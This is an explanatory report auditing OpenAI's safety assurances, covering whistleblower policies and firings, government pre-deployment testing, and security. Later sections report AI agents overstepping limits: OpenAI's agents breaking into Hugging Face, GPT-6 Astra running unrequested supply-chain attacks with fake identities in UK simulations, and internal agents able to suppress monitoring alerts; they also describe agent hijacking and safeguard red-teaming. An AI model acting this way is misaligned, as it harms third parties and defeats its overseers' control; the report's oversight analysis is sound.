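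Warren and Trahan were more interested in whether the channel worked. They asked how many reports there had been, how OpenAI had told staff about the hotline, what came of each case, and what the company would do to end the "code of silence". They noted that employees seemed to have aired their safety concerns publicly only after a product was out. As an example of what a whistleblower can achieve, they cited a 2022 test of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine in India, which took place before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied the test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

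It is unclear whether OpenAI answered either letter in full. There are no known public figures on use of the Integrity Line, and those would be the most useful evidence for judging the hotline.

### Testimony and the first published policy

On 17 September 2024, William Saunders, one of the signatories, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. He said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Under the old terms, he could well have received a lawyer's letter for saying this, but there is no report that OpenAI acted against him. His testimony is decent evidence that a former employee could speak to Congress by then, but weaker evidence that current staff could, because they risk losing their salaries.

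The following month OpenAI published its three-page *Raising Concerns Policy*, and in January 2026 it replaced this with a much longer version.

| Question | October 2024 policy | January 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports? | Managers, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line | For safety concerns, the compliance team, which also runs the Integrity Line |
| Can staff stay anonymous? | Yes, and OpenAI forbids staff to seek out the person's identity | Yes, and OpenAI says it cannot access identifying metadata |
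| Is there a route outside? | Government agencies that enforce laws | Government agencies, law enforcement and Congress, without telling OpenAI first |
| What protects them? | A ban on retaliation, even if the concern proves unfounded | A ban on retaliation, which OpenAI now defines |
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Yes |

In the first version, OpenAI promised to investigate reports of misconduct, but it sent concerns about its "business or policy choices", including launches, to the teams responsible for those choices. A complaint that a launch was rushed could therefore have gone to the team in charge of that launch.

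The 2026 version puts AI safety concerns in a separate category, which includes breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. The compliance team reviews them with subject experts and can take them to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI stresses that this review is not a formal investigation. The team checks whether the right people are making a decision with enough information, so it can close a case without judging whether the decision was a good one.

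The revision also answers one of the SEC whistleblowers' allegations by removing any doubt about whether staff need consent before going to the authorities. OpenAI adds on its website that the ban on revealing trade secrets, which also covers former staff, is subject to the right to make protected disclosures. This is the closest OpenAI has come to publicly answering Warren and Trahan's question about which document governs.

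Some things got worse or stayed the same. The policy's main text no longer contains the sentence forbidding staff to try to identify anyone who reports a concern anonymously. The policy covers former employees, whom the signatories wanted to include, only in an appendix for the European Union. The outside authorities that OpenAI lists are all public bodies.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who work in AI and want to raise concerns, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations and called the policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI developer. It also warned that an internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless the company says so, and that most US technology workers are employed "at will", meaning their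 employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI had discussed its findings with OpenAI, which said it was already working on the revision.

OpenAI compares well with its rivals on publishing its whistleblowing policy. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private. Anthropic has since published one covering breaches of its own safety framework.

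### The disputes of 2026

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, the same month it published its new policy. In the preceding weeks she had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and her coauthors, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, argue that the deeper problem is that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

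That September, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The reporters saw the messages. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said OpenAI added no security measures. An anonymous hotline would hardly have helped, because the executives already had the warning and went ahead.

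The most serious dispute came around 1 October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information. Balesni wrote that the company told him he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Korbak wrote that he got no details and nothing in writing, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to it and the IT department had failed to remove that access.

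OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," a research leader wrote in a memo to staff. Greg Casar, the congressman who had questioned OpenAI about Hugging Face, said it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

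Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information the three shared and how OpenAI had treated others who broke the same rules. In a similar case, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't sent the board a security memo. OpenAI disputes that the memo led to his firing.

The firings also exposed a limit of the published policy. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who go to government bodies, but METR is a nonprofit. The policy also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. OpenAI could therefore argue that it kept to its policy even if Balesni and Korbak are right about why they lost their jobs. The 2024 signatories had asked for protection for staff who approached an independent expert organisation, and METR is probably the sort they had in mind.

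Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, had welcomed the policy in January, but he now saw the firings as proof that it is dangerous to let AI companies police themselves (Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

### What the law adds

OpenAI published its new policy eleven days after California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Some of the improvements may therefore be due more to the law than to what Kwon told the senators.

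The act forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to address the problem. The worried researcher with the shortened tests would now have a case if she thought the model could cause a disaster on that scale and her job was to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments limited the protection to employees with such jobs, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that the amendments weakened safeguards critics had wanted. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on older laws.

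Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. AIWI found four of the act's requirements missing from OpenAI's policy:

- monthly updates to the person who made the report
- quarterly reports to officers and directors
- yearly notices to staff about their rights
- a separate process for cases that involve senior leaders

OpenAI may do all of these without mentioning them in the policy. It also appears to open its channel to all staff, which is more than the act requires.

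Using only the Integrity Line can leave an employee without some federal protection. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme, cover only people who have reported to the SEC. AIWI cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That doesn't necessarily mean reporting internally is more dangerous, since most people probably tell their employer first. But the ruling is a good reason to see a lawyer before using any company's hotline.

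OpenAI acknowledges in the appendix to its policy that EU law can protect a person who goes to the press when the company or an authority has failed to act in time, or when the danger to the public is imminent. This is close to the signatories' most contentious demand. An OpenAI employee in Dublin may therefore have a right to warn the public when a colleague in San Francisco does not.

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that its AI poses, even where no law requires a response. That last category would address the signatories' 2024 complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws covered only illegal acts. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous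 consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. Trahan, who had questioned OpenAI in 2024, included such protections in a draft federal AI law that she released in June 2026 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that the draft would also override state laws on model development for three years. The wording of that clause could determine whether California's protections for AI staff survive.

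## Checking early model access for government testers

Government testers who examine a model themselves don't have to rely on company employees, who may have to risk their jobs to report a rushed safety test. In the ninth question of their letter, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published, the five senators asked OpenAI to commit to making its "next foundation model" available to US government agencies for "pre-deployment testing, review, analysis, and assessment". In a footnote, they cited a Politico story about the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had struggled to get models from leading developers before release.

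OpenAI said in its July reply, and Altman said in a post the next day, that the company was still in talks with the US AI Safety Institute. Four weeks later, the institute announced a signed agreement.

### What the August 2024 agreement covers

The memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed cover access to major new models before and after release. According to NIST's announcement of 29 August, the institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its UK counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

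OpenAI's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute went beyond the senators' question, which concerned only one model and only the period before its release. But the senators had asked about government agencies in general, and OpenAI signed with one small institute. That limit turned out to matter little, because the institute brought in experts from four other agencies when it tested an OpenAI model that autumn.

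The text of the memorandum does not seem to be public, and NIST's announcement leaves out most of the practical terms:

- how long before a release the institute gets the model
- which models count as "major"
- whether the testers get the model with its safeguards or without them
- whether the institute can publish its findings if the company objects
- what the company must do if the testers find something serious

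Because the memoranda are not binding, OpenAI could have released a model without showing it to the government. The institute could have complained publicly but could not have fined the company or stopped the release. It also needed OpenAI's goodwill to get access to the next model, which might make testers reluctant to publish harsh findings.

There is still a fair case for the voluntary approach. The institute signed its first agreements ten months after the executive order that led to its creation, probably sooner than Congress would have passed a law. A company that cooperates willingly may also give testers more than a law would require, such as versions of a model with the safeguards removed. Testers have some legal protection against deceit, because a material lie to them would be a crime under section 1001.

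### How a pre-deployment test works

A test before release has six steps, and at each one the company or the testers make a choice that affects how useful the result is.

1. **Access.** The company lets the testers use the model, normally over a remote connection. An early version may be weaker than the one customers get. Testers who want to know what the model could do for a determined attacker need a version that doesn't refuse requests, while testers who want to know whether the refusals hold up need the version with all its safeguards.
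2. **Scope.** The testers choose which dangers to look for. A model that is poor at hacking may still be good at biology, so a clean result in one field says nothing about the others.
3. **Time.** In a few days, testers can run the tests they already have. They need longer to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model, and longer still to build new tests for it.
4. **Methods.** Lists of questions are cheap to run, but a model may have seen published ones in training. Tasks in which the model has to use software to reach a goal are closer to real misuse. An expert who works with the model can notice things that no test was looking for, though the findings are harder to compare between models.
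5. **Feedback.** The company can act on findings that arrive while it is still working on the model. Findings that arrive the evening before the launch will probably go into the plan for the next version.
6. **Publication.** Without a published report, the public has to trust the company's summary of what the testers found.

Developers can't easily give testers early access to the final version of a model, because that version exists only shortly before launch. Testers who start early get more time, but with an earlier version. One solution is to keep testing through several versions, as the UK institute did with OpenAI in 2025.

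A model's failures are also hard to interpret. If it fails to break into a test server, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it clumsy instructions or too few attempts. Success is much stronger evidence, since it shows that the model can do the task.

### The joint test of o1

The best-documented US government test of an OpenAI model is the test of o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested it jointly, with each running its own tests. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and on 18 December the institutes published a long technical report and a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

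The testers had o1 for "a limited period" and did not say how many days. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) add in the technical report that their version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release and had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their instructions to the model and added simple ways for it to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

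They examined three fields: hacking, biology, and the development of software and AI. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with hacking, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

For most tasks, the testers ran o1 as an agent, a program that takes a series of steps towards a goal. Their software sent the model a description of the task, the available tools and a record of its actions so far. The model replied with a command, which the software ran on an isolated machine before adding the result to the record. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The testers first ran the agent on a small set of practice tasks, read the results by hand and fixed the problems they found. Then they ran the full set, found more bugs,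 used the practice tasks to fix them, and ran the full set again.

The US hacking test used 40 public challenges from competitions where people break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. Each model, including o1, had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The headline score counts a challenge as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. This is sensible for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't, but it produces much higher scores than a single attempt would. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten.

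For comparison, the testers ran the same tests on o1-preview and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, and on two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | o1 | Best of the comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| US, 40 hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK, hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| UK, hacking tasks for someone with 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 36% | 46% |
| US, improving a machine-learning model (average score) | 48% | 49% |
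| UK, software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK, general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

The two institutes ranked o1 differently on hacking. In the US test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the next-best model solved 14. The testers put the standard error, a measure of how far chance can move a score, at about 8 percentage points for each model, so the 10-point gap alone is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that no other model did. It solved one of these three in all ten attempts, another in three, and the last in one. In the UK test, o1 came out behind, but the harder group contained 13 tasks, so a 10-point gap there is about one task.

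The time the first team in the competition took to solve each US challenge gives a rough comparison to people. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes.

The results on biology are more limited. Without extra software, o1 did worse than human experts on multiple-choice questions in every category except reading tables. It improved when the US testers gave it bioinformatics tools, most clearly on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

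Overall, o1 performed about as well as models already on the market, except in cryptography, where it was stronger. The testers said their results should not be read as a judgement on whether the model was safe or fit for release. They measured o1's abilities and did not report on whether its safeguards would hold. The UK institute wrote that it couldn't estimate the upper limit of those abilities in the time it had. It ran no tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and only two expert-level cybersecurity tasks. Both institutes also spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, so an attacker with a bigger budget might have got more out of the model.

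OpenAI received the initial findings before it released o1, but neither institute says how long before, or whether the company changed anything in response. In its safety document for the launch, OpenAI mentioned the two institutes' tests but left out the results, which customers did not learn until 13 days later.

The o1 test is strong evidence that OpenAI gave US testers the early access it had agreed to. Three months after the signing, they had a major model before the public did, and they published a report detailed enough for others to criticise. The test is weaker evidence that o1 was safe, as the testers said.

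### Which model was the "next foundation model"

The senators and Altman both referred to OpenAI's "next foundation model" without saying which model they meant, and at least four releases could qualify. OpenAI had said in May 2024 that it had begun training its next frontier model, which many people assumed would be GPT-5.

By release date, the next foundation model after Altman's post was o1-preview, which came out six weeks later, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's launch announcement said that it had given the US and UK institutes early access to a research version. OpenAI's agreement with the US institute was then two weeks old. Unless OpenAI had shared the model before signing, the US testers had at most 14 days with it before release, which is very little time to test a new kind of model.

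The evidence of early government access is strongest for the full version of o1, but o1 fits the term "next model" slightly less well because it was the finished version of o1-preview. Treating it as the next model makes sense if a preview doesn't count as a proper release.

OpenAI got much of the improvement in o1 by training a model to reason rather than by making the underlying model bigger. If only a new underlying model counts as the next foundation model, that was arguably GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and described as its largest so far. GPT-4.5 is also the candidate with the least evidence about early access, and whether US testers had it before release is unknown.

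Most of the public would probably have taken OpenAI's "next foundation model" to mean GPT-5, the next whole number, which came out in August 2025. According to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, the US testers had early access under a newly signed, updated agreement and examined the model's hacking, biological and chemical capabilities.

OpenAI therefore appears to have kept its pledge on three of the four readings, though for o1-preview and GPT-5 the evidence is the company's own account. The choice of reading matters less than it did in July 2024, because the memorandum covers "major new models" in general. Whether access continued is a harder test of the pledge.

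### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The next month, the administration's AI Action Plan assigned CAISI to lead national security evaluations of AI models.

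The institute only partly made the shift from safety to promoting the industry that many people had expected. CAISI became the industry's main government contact for testing and took on work more related to competition, such as evaluating the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models. But it kept testing whether American models could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, Tom's Hardware reports.

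OpenAI's description of its work with CAISI mentions hacking, chemical and biological risks, and "other national security-relevant domains". It doesn't explicitly mention how well a model can help develop other AI systems, which the o1 test covered, though the last category might include this. The omission would matter to the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, many of whom worried about AI that people can no longer control.

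CAISI also lacks a permanent legal basis. Congress has considered bills to give it one but had passed none by May 2026. That spring the government pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days and replaced him with Chris Fall. The *Washington Post*, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, his former employer. A company with a voluntary agreement can hardly rely on CAISI having the same people or priorities when its next model is ready.

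### The tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

The most detailed account of CAISI's later work with OpenAI comes from the company itself. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and use a computer on a customer's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped the team understand how the product worked. The team tried to break it later, on the version customers were already using.

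CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. The team first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from using them, but then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

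This result reflects well on CAISI and on OpenAI's speed, but it also shows a limit of early access, since the flaws reached customers even though the team had seen the product before launch.

From May 2025, the UK institute tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons, and it continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it versions of the models with some protections removed, prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor for abuse. The two teams met about once a week. When the testers found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and the testers tried again.

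The UK team sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded with changes to the product, stricter enforcement and extra training for its detection software. According to OpenAI, the testers could still get around the whole system by the end, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings that would probably have got an ordinary user banned. OpenAI had an interest in presenting these events favourably, but its account is easier to believe because it admits a long list of faults in its product.

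OpenAI concludes that continuing collaboration can be more useful than a single test before a launch. That seems right, but it also suits the company, because outsiders can say by the launch date whether a pre-launch test happened.

### The revised agreements of 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI's update was the one the company mentioned when it launched GPT-5 or a later one.

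NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds some details missing from the 2024 announcement. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not say how many involved OpenAI, and it still gave no minimum period of access and no rule on publication.

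Classified testing lets testers compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks, which no private company could do alone. But the public may never see the most important findings, so outsiders can no longer infer much about the amount of testing from a short public record.

A month later, OpenAI said it would comply with President Trump's voluntary executive order on AI (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Dent's headline closely resembled those of August 2024, but this time the government soon did more than review a model.

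### GPT-5.6 and the White House

In late June 2026, Altman told staff that the government had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. The request was about cybersecurity and came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

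OpenAI showed the government its three GPT-5.6 models and their capabilities before the launch, then limited access to around 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI did not name the organisations. Altman wrote to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

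OpenAI complied reluctantly. "This is not our preferred long term model," Altman wrote in the memo, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Earlier that month, a directive from the Commerce Department had led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from customers. After seeing this happen to a rival, OpenAI may not have felt free to turn down a polite request.

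As far as is known, the 2024 memorandum gave the institute no power to delay or halt a release, which Warren and Trahan had asked about. By 2026, though, the White House could get a release restricted by asking. It is not publicly known whether CAISI tested GPT-5.6, or whether a test result prompted the White House's request.

In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. A month later it had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). So outsiders can't check whether a company is following it.

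### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, initially to a limited set of organisations. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, so the case for government testing before release was stronger than for any other OpenAI release since 2024.

OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the delay to the company's own evaluations and to the time it needed to strengthen its safeguards. It mentions outside testers of the protections against misuse but no US government test. CAISI may well have had access to the model, given what OpenAI had promised in June, but there is no public confirmation.

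The UK institute did test Astra before its release and published findings on 28 September. It placed the model in a simulation that involved no real systems, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people use, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were off limits. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra created fake identities to get its code into simulated open-source projects.

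OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. It had set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it couldn't solve its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests put the models in different situations. A model could learn to avoid one kind of trap and still misbehave elsewhere. But a customer who had read only the company's account would have expected Astra to behave better than the other model in the UK test too. This is the strongest argument in the record for independent testing and for publishing the results. The UK results came out 25 days after the launch. CAISI is not known to have published anything comparable on Astra.

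### OpenAI's main releases and US government access

In the table, "Unknown" means the question is open, not that OpenAI refused access or that no test took place. The findings column covers US testers unless it names the UK.

| Release | Date | Did US testers have it before release? | For how long? | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Yes, a research version, according to OpenAI | Unknown | None known |
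| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Yes | "A limited period" | Joint US and UK report, 18 December 2024 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Yes, according to OpenAI's safety document | Unknown | None known |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Yes, but the attacks on it came after release | Unknown | OpenAI's summary, September 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes, according to OpenAI's safety document | Unknown | No full report known |
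| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Late 2025 to mid-2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | Late June 2026, limited | The government saw it; a CAISI test is unknown | Unknown | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | UK findings, 28 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The third column is the most favourable to OpenAI. From September 2024 to August 2025, OpenAI reported giving US government testers access before most of its major releases, and the o1 report independently confirms one of these cases. The column for length of access is entirely blank. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the testing was thorough or cursory. OpenAI or CAISI could publish them without revealing anything about a model's weaknesses.

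Public reporting of these tests has got worse. The first published test under the agreement had a technical report with scores for each challenge, and no later US test of an OpenAI model is known to have produced a similar report. The public can check less of CAISI's work than in 2024, though its total of 40 evaluations suggests that it may be doing more and better work.

### Whether a test has changed a release

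No US government test is publicly known to have led OpenAI to delay, restrict or cancel a model. The closest case is ChatGPT agent, where CAISI's findings led to fixes after launch. The UK institute's work changed GPT-5's safeguards before launch, which is probably the clearest effect any government tester has had on an OpenAI release. The US government did change the release of GPT-5.6, but the request came from White House offices. OpenAI attributes Astra's delay to its own evaluations.

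The US tests may still have been useful. The testers found o1 to be roughly level with models already on sale, so they gave OpenAI little reason to hold it back. Companies can also fix problems that testers report, and neither side has to tell the public. CAISI's agreements are meant to drive "voluntary product improvements", in NIST's words, and outsiders wouldn't see many of these.

To show that a test had an effect, OpenAI or CAISI would have to disclose when the testers reported a problem, what it was in general terms, and what OpenAI did about it before launch. OpenAI disclosed nearly all of this for the UK institute's work on GPT-5, so it can be done without helping attackers.

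In a statement on state and federal law, OpenAI now argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that Congress should strengthen CAISI to do it. A law could settle questions the memoranda leave open, such as how many days testers get. It would probably replace state rules with a national standard, which OpenAI also wants.

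## Checking the assurances on outside testers, the safety committee and security

Besides government testing, Kwon wrote to the senators about independent experts, a board committee, the security of OpenAI's models, its monitoring of released products and its 2023 commitments to the White House. Most of these clearly existed in some form, so an outsider needs evidence that they worked.

| Question | What Kwon pointed to | What would confirm it |
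|---|---|---|
| 5. Protecting models from theft | The recruitment of General Nakasone, and research grants | An outside security audit and a dated list of breaches |
| 7. Independent testing before release | More than 100 outside experts on GPT-4o | Test dates before the launch, and reports the testers wrote themselves |
| 8. Independent experts in testing and governance | The Safety and Security Committee | A committee decision that management had not wanted |
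| 10. Monitoring after release | Closed accounts of hostile operations | The share of planted misuse that OpenAI catches |
| 11. Retrospective impact assessments | Nothing | A published comparison of expected and actual harm |
| 12. The White House commitments | The commitments themselves | A record of what OpenAI did on each one |

### GPT-4o and the Preparedness Framework

Kwon's example of outside testing was GPT-4o, the same model whose testing had drawn complaints from staff. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, five months before GPT-4o's launch. Under the framework's first version, staff rated a model low, medium, high or critical for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting without human control. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower on all four with its safeguards in place. Management decided whether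 to release a model, and the board could overturn the decision.

Staff had objected to OpenAI allowing only a week for these tests, and the company had denied cutting corners. A member of the preparedness team, which ran them, told the *Washington Post* that a week had been enough, although the schedule was squeezed. A week may well be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to investigate an odd result, or to strengthen a safeguard and test again.

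Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, concluded that OpenAI had not met the framework's own requirements for GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes for a release, that it had evaluated GPT-4o "in accordance with our Preparedness Framework". Both could be partly right, because the framework set procedures as well as risk limits. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk because of persuasion, which was within the limit, and nobody has shown that it deserved a higher rating. The senators still had reason to care about the procedures, because testing a more dangerous model in the same hurry could miss something serious. Dated test results and a record of who approved the launch, and when, would settle the disagreement, but OpenAI is not known to have published either.

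Kwon's figure of more than 100 experts matches the GPT-4o system card, which OpenAI published on 8 August 2024, about twelve weeks after the model's launch. The testers spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They worked in four phases, the first three through an internal tool and the last through the full iPhone app. But testing ran from early March to late June, and GPT-4o launched on 13 May, so roughly six of the sixteen weeks came after the public release.

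OpenAI has a decent explanation for this. It released only GPT-4o's text and image features in May and added the new voice mode later, so the late phases may have come before the release of the feature they were testing. A reader would need to know how many of the 100 testers had worked on the text model by 13 May to check Kwon's answer properly.

Kwon also mentioned products that OpenAI had held back. OpenAI released one of them, the video generator Sora, in December 2024, about ten months after first showing it. Video generation uses a lot of compute, which was scarce, so the delay alone doesn't show that OpenAI held Sora back for safety. A list of the risks that OpenAI fixed in those ten months would be better evidence.

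### The framework after GPT-4o

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and says the reasoning model o3 was its first launch under the new version. The company stopped tracking persuasion, the risk behind GPT-4o's medium rating, and began tracking AI self-improvement. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI has applied the thresholds to updates as well as to new models. In August 2026 it assessed two updated GPT-5.6 models, found that neither reached its High threshold for self-improvement, and kept the safeguards from the original release. It measured dangerous capabilities at the models' maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound, and everyday safety at the lowest setting, which most customers use. This is sensible, because an attacker will choose the strongest setting.

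The omissions have been more serious. One was the lack of certain safeguards in the February 2026 release, which Casar's group later raised. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on "loss of control" dangers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the watchdog thought this might break California's AI safety law. An outsider can check this charge more easily than the complaint about GPT-4o, by seeing whether the assessments are public.

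### Security and monitoring

Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and brought knowledge of foreign espionage. His appointment is weak evidence that the company's models were hard to steal. Three months later, Saunders testified that hundreds of engineers could have stolen them.

No theft of an OpenAI model is publicly known. The senators had asked about theft, which is a different failure from the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents broke out. But preventing either requires isolated machines, tight control of passwords and people watching the logs.

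California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called it "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he describes.

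In the suit, Bonta also argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The allegations have not yet been tested in court.

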